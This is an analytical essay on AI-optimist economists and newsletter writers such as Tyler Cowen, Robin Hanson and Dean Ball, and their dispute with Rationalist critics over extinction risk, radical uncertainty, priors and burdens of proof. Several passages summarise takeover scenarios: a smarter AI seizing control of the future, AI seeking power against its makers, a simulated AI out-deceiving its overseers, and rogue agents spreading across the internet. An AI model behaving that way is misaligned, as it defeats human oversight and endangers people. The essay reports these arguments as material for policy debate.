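# The case for AI optimism in policy newsletters and economist blogs

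## Who the writers are and what they claim

Since 2023 a small group of economists and policy writers has argued, mostly on blogs and Substack newsletters, that fears of an AI catastrophe are overstated or lead to the wrong remedies. An "AI-optimist policy writer" is anyone in this group who expects AI to do more good than harm and opposes most proposed restrictions on its development. Such a writer may still see some risk of catastrophe, and some say so plainly. Their usual opponents are the Rationalist writers, a loose circle around the website LessWrong that includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Most of that circle think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility.

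The debate reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, collected signatures for a six-month pause on AI progress. In Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. One reply was the economist Robin Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in Quillette that quotes Yudkowsky's forecast that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die."

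That forecast describes the clearest case of an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition is open to interpretation. Hanson considers a future in which people live comfortably while AIs, having grown rich under ordinary property rules, run civilization. Many critics find that future unacceptable, but Hanson clearly minds it less. So two people can give the same P(doom), meaning the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe, yet disagree about which outcomes count and by what year. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

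### The writers

Tyler Cowen is the most widely read of the economists. He is a professor at George Mason University in Virginia, and The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* also lists him as director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution. He also writes for The Free Press, an online publication that reprinted his main essay on AI. In that essay, Cowen (2023) calls AI a "transformational" advance that will do considerably more good than harm, says that nobody can foresee its longer-term results, and concludes that the United States should go ahead with it. He considers extinction a "distant possibility", like every other specific future one might imagine. He still wants people to work on alignment, and has funded some of this work through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

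Hanson teaches economics at the same university and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He expects what he calls "lawful capitalism," in which many organizations supply many AIs, and law and competition push those AIs to behave in ways customers like. Well before ChatGPT, he argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and the resources had other uses in the meantime.

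Bryan Caplan, of the newsletter Bet On It, is the third George Mason economist and the most dismissive of the three about extinction. "I scoff at the prospect," writes Caplan (2026) in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He is nearly as doubtful that AI will do anything else dramatic soon.

Noah Smith, who has a PhD in economics but no university post, writes Noahpinion full time. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) concedes that a superintelligent AI might conceivably kill everyone, but says he is "not very afraid" of it and would rather see how far technology can take humanity than stagnate. His tone became gloomier within two months. James Pethokoukis works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and writes Faster, Please! He describes himself there as "pretty darn optimistic" but warns readers not to expect the economy to change overnight.

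Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, is the most combative of the group. He thought *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out nearly everyone in 2030, deserved derisive tweets more than a formal rebuttal, but he wrote a rebuttal for City Journal. He argues that AI research is heading for diminishing returns and that regulation burdens startups and protects incumbents.

Dean Ball writes Hyperdimensional and has worked at OpenAI since July 2026. He takes the technology more seriously than most of the others. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with him, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and considers the use of AI for bioweapon research a real threat. Ball still holds that a democratic government is meant to react to problems after the public has felt them.

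Cowen, Hanson and Caplan work in the same department, and Ball was once a research fellow at Mercatus, so agreement among the four does not amount to four independent opinions.

### Three claims under one label

The word "optimist" runs together three separate claims:

- AI will transform the economy and society, mostly for the better.
- AI will change things slowly, because economies absorb new technology slowly.
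- The danger is real, but regulating now would make matters worse.

Cowen and Smith both expect AI to be transformative. Cowen writes that Americans have lived for decades in a bubble "outside of history", with no radical technological change, and that AI is about to end it. Smith (2026) goes further on capability, writing in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that people are losing their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet and will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger." Smith's belief that AI will be transformative is much stronger than his belief that the results will be good.

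In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan predicts that AI, like electricity or the internet, will take decades to have its full effect. Pethokoukis agrees that change will be slow. In *AI anxiety*, in Faster, Please!, he notes that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI, and that large, regulated organizations must rebuild their data systems, procedures and training before they gain much from it. He also makes bottleneck arguments from growth economics.

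Chau also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason. He says every major research field follows an S-curve, in which discoveries come quickly at first, then slow as the remaining problems get harder faster than the tools improve. His claim is about the technology, whereas Pethokoukis is willing to grant fast technical progress and makes a claim about the customers. In February 2026 Smith saw no sign that AI progress was slowing. He cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human. If Smith is right, that would weaken Chau's argument but not Pethokoukis's, because a hospital with a better model would still have to redesign its record-keeping.

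Hanson doesn't fit either column neatly. He expects change to be "mostly gradual (albeit rapid)", and he distinguishes fast change from lumpy change, in which a single invention changes everything at once. The industrial revolution was fast, but such inventions were rare even then. He allows that an economy dominated by AI might grow so quickly that people alive today would see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. But he rejects the idea of a sudden jump in which one system leaves all its rivals behind before anyone can respond.

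Most of these writers claim that regulating AI now would do harm, but for different reasons. Cowen argues that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the program notes for EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Chau cites an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could require up to 1,140 compliance hours per business. Hanson would wait until the problems are concrete, though he would extend liability law to AI failures that hurt outsiders more than the firms responsible. Ball most clearly combines an acceptance that AI poses dangers with a distrust of regulation, but he makes exceptions. Since joining OpenAI, he has written of a "small but serious category of risks" that needs collective action, as narrow as possible (Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence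 Age*). Smith fits this group only loosely. He objects to prohibition, arguing against giving up a technology out of fear, and in the same post he offers to suggest ways of reducing the risk.

Readers can't consistently agree with all of these writers, because some expect transformation and others expect slow change. Ryan Bourne, hosting a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, said technologists talk about annual growth jumping from about 2.5 percent to 10, 15 or 20 percent, while most economists would call an extra half a percentage point a big effect. After ten years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year is about a third larger, while one growing at 15 percent is four times as large. Caplan has bet that gross world product will not reach four times its 2024 level in any year through 2044, which amounts to betting against average growth of a little over 7 percent.

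The two forecasts conflict less over a longer timescale. Electricity spread slowly and still transformed nearly everything, and Caplan's own comparison allows for that. The disagreement is then about the next ten or twenty years, the period that policy is about. If Caplan and Pethokoukis are right about those years, change will be slow enough to notice trouble and correct it, but the benefits lost to a year's delay in AI development would also be fairly small. If AI remakes the economy within a decade, the benefits lost to delay would be very large, and so would the harm from a mistake. An argument is inconsistent if it uses the slow forecast to play down the danger and the fast one to object to regulators slowing AI down.

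The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the most enthusiastic optimists agree with people worried about AI safety that capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way. Those worried about safety also believe that this acceleration brings a nontrivial chance of extinction. For an investor, he says, the opposite of the safety view is "it's all a bubble." Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, similarly says the dispute is about whether AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, the car and the internet, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025. On that question Caplan is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to his colleague Cowen, and Ball is closer to Yudkowsky than to Caplan.

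The split became visible in July 2026, when Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced an open letter stating that AI could drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to build guardrails and institutions. Cowen signed it. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who blogs as The Grumpy Economist, objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", as quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). On the Cato podcast, Cochrane hopefully ranked AI with the steam engine, but he expected productivity to rise slowly and wanted someone to document a market failure before proposing a rule. Cowen's signature is weak evidence that he wants much regulation, since the organizers won such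 broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague, as Axios notes.

### Who reads them, and who employs them

These few newsletters deserve attention because their readers have some say over AI. The most direct testimony comes from Smith, who wrote in June 2026 that he trades ideas daily with congressional staffers, political advisers, chief executives, and corporate researchers and engineers. This is his own account, and he gave it while complaining that his influence had shrunk over the previous two years. He blamed populist politicians who had stopped listening to policy experts, writers who had turned from one another toward their paying subscribers, and AI-written text that took up readers' attention.

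It is easier to show that editors and other columnists repeat these writers. The Free Press introduced Cowen's 2023 essay as the best so far on its subject. The day after the essay first appeared, Smith (2023) called it very good but disputed its premise because he thought radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade. George Mason University (2023) advertised that The New Yorker had quoted Hanson on AI fears. Asia Times reprinted Smith's post about his shrinking influence. In his column on safety and investing, Yglesias answered a challenge from Cowen that none of his readers had asked about. From the New World has had Ball as a podcast guest, so the writers also feature one another. These anecdotes show that the arguments circulate among people who write about policy, but they are very weak evidence about whether any legislator changed a vote.

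Ball comes closest to a documented path from newsletter to policy. From April to August 2025 he was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Executives at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he has long been a fellow, list his newsletter first among the ways he has shaped AI policy, though they have an interest in saying so (Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*). Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a hostile profile by a watchdog group, credits his White House job to Michael Kratsios, who heads that office and once sat on the foundation's board, so Ball's professional network may have mattered as much as his writing.

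On July 6, 2026, Ball joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a new team that works on the company's internal governance and public policy, including proposals for legislation. He remains a nonresident fellow at the foundation. Ball says in his announcement, *That Untravell'd World*, that nobody at OpenAI will approve or edit his newsletter, though he may have to keep quiet about lawsuits and unreleased products. He also says he expects no stark disagreement with the company's leaders, because he already shares many of their objectives.

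The record supports him on that last point. The Revolving Door Project notes that Ball has repeatedly supported federal preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law on the same matter, and that this is one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. He and the company also opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball opposed the bill well before OpenAI paid him, so his salary cannot explain that position. His posts since July 2026 are different because he now has a financial stake in one of the companies that would have to follow the rules he discusses.

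## The argument from radical uncertainty

Cowen published his main argument on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), is the essay that The Free Press later reprinted. It has almost nothing in it about how AI systems work. That is deliberate, since Cowen thinks anyone who argues over the details of today's AI will miss the historical point. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

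1. Nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology.
2. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, and that includes extinction.
3. People who argue about the distant future for long enough drift toward pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a functioning order.
4. The stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so "no change" is not an option.
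5. AI offers very large gains.
6. So "we should take the plunge."

Cowen's evidence for unpredictability is historical. When printing began, he says, no one had any real idea what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps the Wars of Religion. He says the same was true at the start of the fossil fuel era and when people first used fire. He thinks we can make short-term predictions, though imperfectly, but that no one can predict further ahead, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He calls the right attitude "radical agnosticism."

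Cowen's claim about pessimism is psychological. A good future depends on millions of people and institutions fitting together in ways nobody can describe beforehand, while "boom!" is a complete account of a bad one. So the longer someone reasons from a blank page, the worse things look. Cowen says one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should step in at this point. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the scattered knowledge an economy runs on, and Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Cowen may well be right about this tendency, but it only explains how someone could become too pessimistic and doesn't show whether a particular pessimistic argument is wrong.

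Much of Cowen's argument depends on the claim that stability is ending. He says most living Americans have known both technological calm, which AI is about to end, and relative physical safety under American dominance, which the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end. He raises an objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that upheaval is coming anyway, so the sensible question is "do we at least get something for our trouble?" He thinks we do with AI, because more people would have access to intelligence, AI could help with other existential risks, and the United States could keep its lead over China.

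### Deciding without the odds

Whether ignorance is a reason for caution depends partly on how a person makes decisions. Economists use "risk" for cases where people know the odds, as a casino does at roulette, and "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for cases where nobody has well-founded odds. Cowen puts the long-term effects of AI in the second category.

Most people dislike radical uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, though they have no reason to think either color is scarcer in the second. Economists call this preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion". It makes people warier of the unknown, which is one reason readers on LessWrong found Cowen's reasoning backward.

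A small example shows how much the method of deciding matters. Suppose a government can let AI development go ahead, slow it or stop it, and AI will turn out to be either manageable or dangerous. The payoffs below are invented.

| | AI is manageable | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slow down | 60 | −200 |
| Stop | −20 | −20 |

A person who maximizes expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If the chance of danger is 1 percent, going ahead is worth 89 (0.99 × 100 minus 0.01 × 1,000), slowing down is worth about 57, and stopping is worth −20. At 10 percent, going ahead falls to −10 and slowing down is best, at 34. At 33 percent, all three options have negative values, and stopping is narrowly the best. Slowing down becomes better than going ahead at just under 5 percent.

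Maximin, which requires no probabilities, means picking the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that option is stopping AI development. But a person who follows the rule must give a one-in-a-billion disaster the same weight as a likely one, so she could never board a plane.

A strict precautionary rule forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe until the action's supporters show that it is safe. If only the loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe, this rule forbids going ahead but allows stopping or slowing down. An ambiguity-averse person could also choose to slow down. Suppose she can say only that the chance of danger is between 1 and 20 percent, and she judges each option by its lowest expected value in that range. Going ahead then scores −120, stopping −20 and slowing down 8.

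So someone who refuses to name any probability would struggle to justify "go ahead" using this table. But the table assumes that stopping is fairly safe, which Cowen denies.

### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarizes Cowen's essay as arguing that the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it'll be fine, and calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. An event may come soon even when nobody has any idea of its timing. Alexander says people had used the fallacy for years about the arrival of powerful AI, and then AI moved faster than most of them expected.

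Alexander says he would normally attack the strongest version of an argument, but he had trouble working out what that was here, so he tries three versions.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should stay close to that low rate unless we have strong evidence. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. None has ever come before, so we have no base rate for how often they kill everyone. For AI, one could use a broader category, such as major inventions. There have been perhaps a hundred since agriculture, and none killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about zero. But Alexander can instead count the times a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, such as when Homo habilis succeeded australopithecus and Homo erectus succeeded Homo habilis. He says the successor wiped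 out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100 percent.

A reference class is a set of past cases used to work out a base rate. Rationalist writers call this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and advise against playing it. Alexander's own class is shaky, because australopithecines didn't design Homo habilis, and nobody knows that each new species killed off the last. But he doesn't need it to be right to show that people must justify choosing one class over another, which he says Cowen hasn't done.

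Despite this uncertainty, Cowen compares AI to printing, fire and fossil fuels. He thinks anyone replaying history would accept the printing press "in a heartbeat," and that it was good on net that people went ahead with fire. These inventions resemble AI in that each changed nearly everything, but none could form plans. Any such list also has survivorship bias, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to include it.

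Alexander's second guess is that Cowen is counting scenarios. If there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, its probability is about 1 percent. Of the three guesses, this is the closest to what Cowen wrote, which was that all the possibilities are distant and extinction is merely one of them. In the starship example, the aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead. They might want to buy uranium, or they might thrive at 800 degrees Fahrenheit and be interested in Venus. By imagining enough scenarios like these, one can push the chance that they kill us below half a percent. Alexander objects that nobody has divided the possibilities into scenarios of equal detail and equal likelihood, so counting them doesn't give a probability.

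Cowen would find this objection hard to answer, because extinction is a whole category of futures. If there are a thousand detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and everyone dies in 300 of them, the chance of extinction is 30 percent, even though each future is very unlikely.

The last guess is that a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid. In his account, doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was "no evidence" that it did. The lack of studies was equally consistent with the virus spreading between people. He says that when we can't prove something either way, we have to make a best guess.

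His own guess is a 33 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. He wants a number from Cowen too, and asks whether "distant possibility" means 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that a survey attributed to the median AI researcher. The question is reasonable because, with the payoffs in the table above, each answer leads to a different policy: stopping at 33 percent, going ahead at 1 percent, and slowing down in between.

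Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something other than uncertainty. This rule has the same problem as counting scenarios. If the choices are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't," each gets 50 percent. If they are "AI kills everyone," "AI makes us poorer" and "AI makes us richer," the probability of extinction drops to a third without any new information about AI. Total uncertainty doesn't justify 50 percent any more than it justifies zero. Alexander doesn't derive his own 33 percent in the post either, but says he has thought about the question a lot.

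### The missing premise

"Therefore, it'll be fine" is also an unfair summary, because Cowen never says that everything will be fine. He expects a large absolute quantity of bad disruptions and great upheavals in people's fortunes. When Alexander quotes the essay at length, he leaves out both the question about the plane and Cowen's reply that stability is ending anyway. Without these passages, Cowen seems to go straight from "nobody knows" to "take the plunge." The editor who introduced the essay in The Free Press drew a different argument from it, that this technology "cannot and will not be stopped" and that people should ask how to harness it.

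The argument is stronger with the missing premise restored. Every option has unknown consequences, including America holding back, so uncertainty is no reason to prefer one option to another. AI at least has benefits we can see, so we should choose AI. This version doesn't assume that extinction is unlikely.

The argument assumes, though Cowen doesn't say so, that the unknowns on the different paths are about equally bad. If they are, they cancel out and the choice depends on the visible benefits. But if one path carries a much larger danger of losing everything, the unknowns don't cancel, and the relative dangers still matter even though every path is uncertain.

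Alexander might well have rejected this version too, but he doesn't address it. His objections to the probability claims succeed, but they don't apply to the claim that there is no safe place to stay.

### Mowshowitz and the plane

Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, including the ones Alexander skipped. He agrees with Cowen about far more than their reputations suggest. He thinks almost every invention of the past 10,000 years was good, and that most of the technologies people have slowed or suppressed would have been good too, with exceptions such as bioweapons. He was happy to accept the direct risks of GPT-4. He reads the essay as an application of *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen's book in defense of economic growth, and would follow that book on most policy questions. He disagrees with Cowen about AI systems that become much more capable than people.

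Mowshowitz thinks some things about the long term can be predicted. Someone watching the first humans use fire couldn't have foreseen the steam engine, but might have guessed that humans would multiply, dominate the planet and destroy a good deal that other animals value. He points out that the Greeks told much the same story about Prometheus, in which the gods forbade fire because it would let humans displace them.

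He thinks we can make a forecast of this broad kind about AI. If people build something more intelligent than themselves that runs faster and can copy itself, and somebody gives it a goal, it will by default gain control of the future. He doesn't claim to know how, but he thinks most routes end with the AI in control, and that a good outcome is the specific scenario because it needs particular things to go right. If he's correct, Cowen's point that specific scenarios are unlikely works against Cowen.

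That condition is open to serious doubt. Hanson denies this very default, since he pictures many AIs under ordinary law with no sudden winner, and Mowshowitz says in his reply that the detailed case is beyond its scope. Mowshowitz also argues that, under true agnosticism, most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing humans value. But engineers train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones customers like, rather than picking designs at random from all possible arrangements of matter. This might not make AI safe, but it makes the count of possible arrangements irrelevant, for the same reason that Alexander's count of alien motives is irrelevant.

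Mowshowitz agrees that permanent stability is not possible and says he has no hope of preventing GPT-5. But his best argument is an analogy to boarding a plane. If he were told that he would have to board some plane eventually, he would work on airplane safety rather than board the first one at the gate.

Readers on LessWrong mostly took his side, though for varying reasons. One pointed out that real uncertainty about safety ought to move everybody toward the middle, making optimists gloomier and people like Yudkowsky more hopeful. Another said that Cowen was using the difficulty of long-range forecasting to dismiss technical arguments about immediate effects. An engineer can say that a reactor design may melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilization. The thread also had optimists, one of whom put the danger between 0.1 and 10 percent, based on how developers train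 language models. An expert could check that argument, and Cowen's essay doesn't offer a case for optimism that can be checked in this way.

### Whether the pace matters

Even if people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, as Cowen argues, the danger may still depend on how fast they develop AI.

Suppose that caution by one government achieves nothing, because others will build the same AI just as carelessly. The loss in the "dangerous" column of the payoff table is then 1,000 in every row. Going ahead is now at least as good as the alternatives in both columns, so a person could choose it without knowing anything about the odds. Maximin gives a three-way tie, and the precautionary rule forbids everything, which makes it useless. Cowen's conclusion needs a world like this, and to argue that we live in one he has to rely on his claims about rivalry with China and the failure of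 international cooperation. Those claims don't follow from radical uncertainty, and it's odd to be so sure about geopolitics while being agnostic about everything else.

His support for alignment work makes the difficulty worse. If such work can make AI safer, it matters whether researchers have two years or ten to do it.

A reasonable reply is that extra years help only if people can use them, and safety researchers may not learn much about powerful AI until they have it to study. Anthropic, an AI company whose founders were worried about safety, has said that even the behavior of near-future systems is very hard to predict, and that predicting their safety looks harder still. This is close to Cowen's premise, but the company concluded that it should study the systems closely and prepare for a range of outcomes, which is more cautious than taking the plunge.

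Others also start from ignorance but arrive at the opposite policy. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (September 2026) supported calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others for slower development. The columnist wrote that slowing down is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain." The last condition matters most, and Cowen says little about it. People can learn from going ahead if they can undo their mistakes, but if they can't, waiting has value because they may know more later and still have the choice. Printing and fire did terrible damage, but people had time to respond to it. The columnist's argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, and the column also raises the worry that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over large parts of the internet.

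### Cowen's own forecasts

Cowen claims that AI will do more good than harm, which is a forecast about the long-term effects of a radical technology. A few paragraphs later, he says that no one can make such forecasts.

He has made other forecasts. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he told a New York audience that "AI will not bring mass unemployment," though it would change most jobs, and that Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners had more to fear than truck drivers. In the same talk, he expected AI to raise annual growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. The open letter he signed that July is easier to reconcile with agnosticism because, according to the Cato Institute podcast's summary, it states only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years.

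Cowen's doubts about extinction are older than the essay. In a December 2022 talk at St Andrews, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), he described the worry as AI that "may pulp us into paperclips." He has also said that he has "never been convinced" AI will destroy the world, a remark The Book Haven used as a headline. He seems to have found the extinction story implausible first and supplied the general theory of unpredictability afterward, though someone can be both unconvinced and agnostic.

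One defense of Cowen is that people can predict the direction of a change without predicting its details. A person in 1450 might have had no idea what books would do to Europe and still have been right to bet that cheaper books would be good. Economists routinely reason this way, as when they expect new jobs to appear without knowing which ones. But Mowshowitz does the same when he bets that a more capable intelligence would displace people, though he doesn't know how. Cowen therefore has to either argue with that forecast on its merits or, if broad forecasts aren't legitimate, give up his own.

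### From "nobody can know" to "show me"

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk with Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people whether there was a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that as far as he could tell nobody had produced one in about 20 years. He said that anyone can look at the models for Covid or climate change and their assumptions, and researchers can test them against data, while people worried about AI write very long posts that stack up arguments and raise anxiety. EconTalk's summary, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, describes him as wanting "a more convincing case."

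Some readers pointed Cowen to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model and Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, but those mainly deal with when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Another suggestion was closer to what he had asked for. It breaks a catastrophe into steps: developers build an AI that can plan strategically, its goals differ from theirs, it does serious damage once in use, and nobody can repair the damage. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, produces an overall probability. This is a model, though its inputs are mostly personal judgments. One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses when the AI becomes better at deception than people are at oversight. According to that reader, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

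Cowen was still making the complaint at the end of 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025). A listener who had found it depressing to watch him and Mowshowitz talk past each other asked what would allow a more productive dialogue. Cowen replied that it should be depressing. He said that people who worry more than he does ought to submit their arguments to peer review and build up a literature, and that they still refuse to. He had volunteered to referee papers for free, but nobody had asked him to. He suspected that some of the key figures didn't want the scrutiny. He added that market prices and the views of most superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, didn't support their position either, so the burden of proof was on them.

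Cowen used climate change to show what peer review can do. Under scrutiny, he said, the case for warming held up from many directions, while the claim that its costs are rising turned out to be much weaker. It's a good example, because a peer-reviewed literature can separate the strong parts of a worry from the weak ones, which blog posts often fail to do. Cowen exaggerates the refusal to submit to peer review, since alignment researchers do publish refereed papers at machine-learning conferences. But most of the overall case for extinction risk from AI has appeared in essays and books, where his complaint has some force.

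This differs from Cowen's argument in the 2023 essay, where he said that no one can foresee these futures and that arguing about them creates "an illusion of predictability." A refereed literature on how AI might kill everyone would consist of such arguments. He now accepts that evidence could settle at least part of the question, since he asks for that literature, and that some people's forecasts are worth something, since he cites superforecasters. The newer position is more reasonable, and closer to ordinary skepticism than to radical agnosticism. He also kept the older practical point. In March 2026 he wrote a column for The Free Press under a heading that warned against putting brakes on AI when America's enemies won't.

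A burden of proof still needs a justification. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer, who must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The Irish Times columnist compares AI with drugs, banking and nuclear energy, all industries that can do huge damage. Cowen puts the burden on people worried about AI, and in the retrospective he supports this by pointing out how little they have proved. Whether they should have to prove their case before anyone slows down depends on how bad it would be to slow down needlessly, compared with going ahead when the worries are justified.

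## Why economists start from a low probability of catastrophe

Cowen's burden of proof is easy to accept for someone who already thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. A person's prior, the probability she gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it, can matter more than that evidence. If an argument for catastrophe triples the odds, someone who started at 1 percent ends up at about 3 percent, while someone who started at 30 percent ends up at about 56 percent. They could agree on the strength of the argument and still want different policies.

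### Habits that lower the estimate

Economists learn to expect gradual change that spreads through many firms. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander summarizes Hanson as seeing AI as similar to the Industrial Revolution, when gears led to the steam engine, which led to railroads. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen says that slow adoption may hold AI back more than any lack of intelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that specialists in economic growth were not predicting very rapid growth, and asked, "Who am I to say different from the experts?"

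This is decent evidence about GDP but weaker evidence about catastrophe, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't delay someone who wants to build a weapon with AI.

Economists also expect people to respond to incentives. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book version of a 2008 blog debate, Hanson says that developers have "reasonably strong incentives" to build AIs that cooperate with their makers. But he concedes that if an AI could be extremely destructive, its developer would get a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from failure, so there "might be some grounds for wider regulation." This is the standard economic argument about pollution, and it applies most strongly to the worst outcomes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Hanson thought the most likely cause of failure was poor judgment by people who believed they had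 their AI under control. Yudkowsky replied that testing couldn't guarantee safety, because developers would test an AI under different conditions from those it would face once it became powerful.

Economists also remember how many earlier fears proved exaggerated. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson comparing worries about AI to worries about admitting too many immigrants, or about giving the next generation too much freedom to question tradition. Societies have lived through a lot of both. But immigrants and young people have human bodies and mostly human wants, and the dispute is about whether AIs will want anything compatible with human life.

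### The demand for a formal model

Cowen also asks for models and peer review, as economists habitually do. In April 2023, he asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He wanted "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed.

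In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen argues that if the risk were even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics. If top journals are unfair, he says, authors can post their papers online with the referee reports and let everyone judge. He had looked at three candidates and said they weren't close to what he wanted. One, by Joseph Carlsmith, was a step-by-step estimate, the kind readers suggested to him again after the interview. But he also wrote that "none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong."

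The missing paper is weak evidence against a high probability of catastrophe. In 2023 the field was small and many of its best-known writers had no academic post, so we would expect few papers whether or not the danger was real.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's governance team and had written another of the papers Cowen rejected, partly agreed with him. In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reposted, he said that alignment researchers should have put their arguments into more formal papers, and that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that it is a credible hypothesis that AI will seek power against its makers' wishes. People who accept this, he argued, should want more research whether they put the risk at 10 percent or 90 percent. This is a good argument for funding research,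 but a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know which of those numbers is closer to the truth.

Other people thought a model would be worse than no model. One reader of *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* said that any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Hayek, who used it against economists who claimed more precision than they had. Cowen had also appealed to Hayek in his essay that March.

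Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of demand in 2008. He thought people usually reject a strange idea first and ask for credentials afterward. His example was Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, whose critics wanted technical details and a doctorate. Drexler spent six years supplying both, but Yudkowsky never heard that those critics changed their minds. Hanson answered that expert reviews can still be relevant, and that an author should care most about experts who could build on the work. On that view, a refereed paper may be worth writing even if it persuades none of the people who asked for it.

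Cowen's more recent work makes the demand look odder. In a March 2026 monograph, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he says that the builders of large language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, and their intuitions, and succeeded anyway. If engineers can build systems this capable without a good theory of why they work, the lack of a good theory of how they might go wrong is less reassuring.

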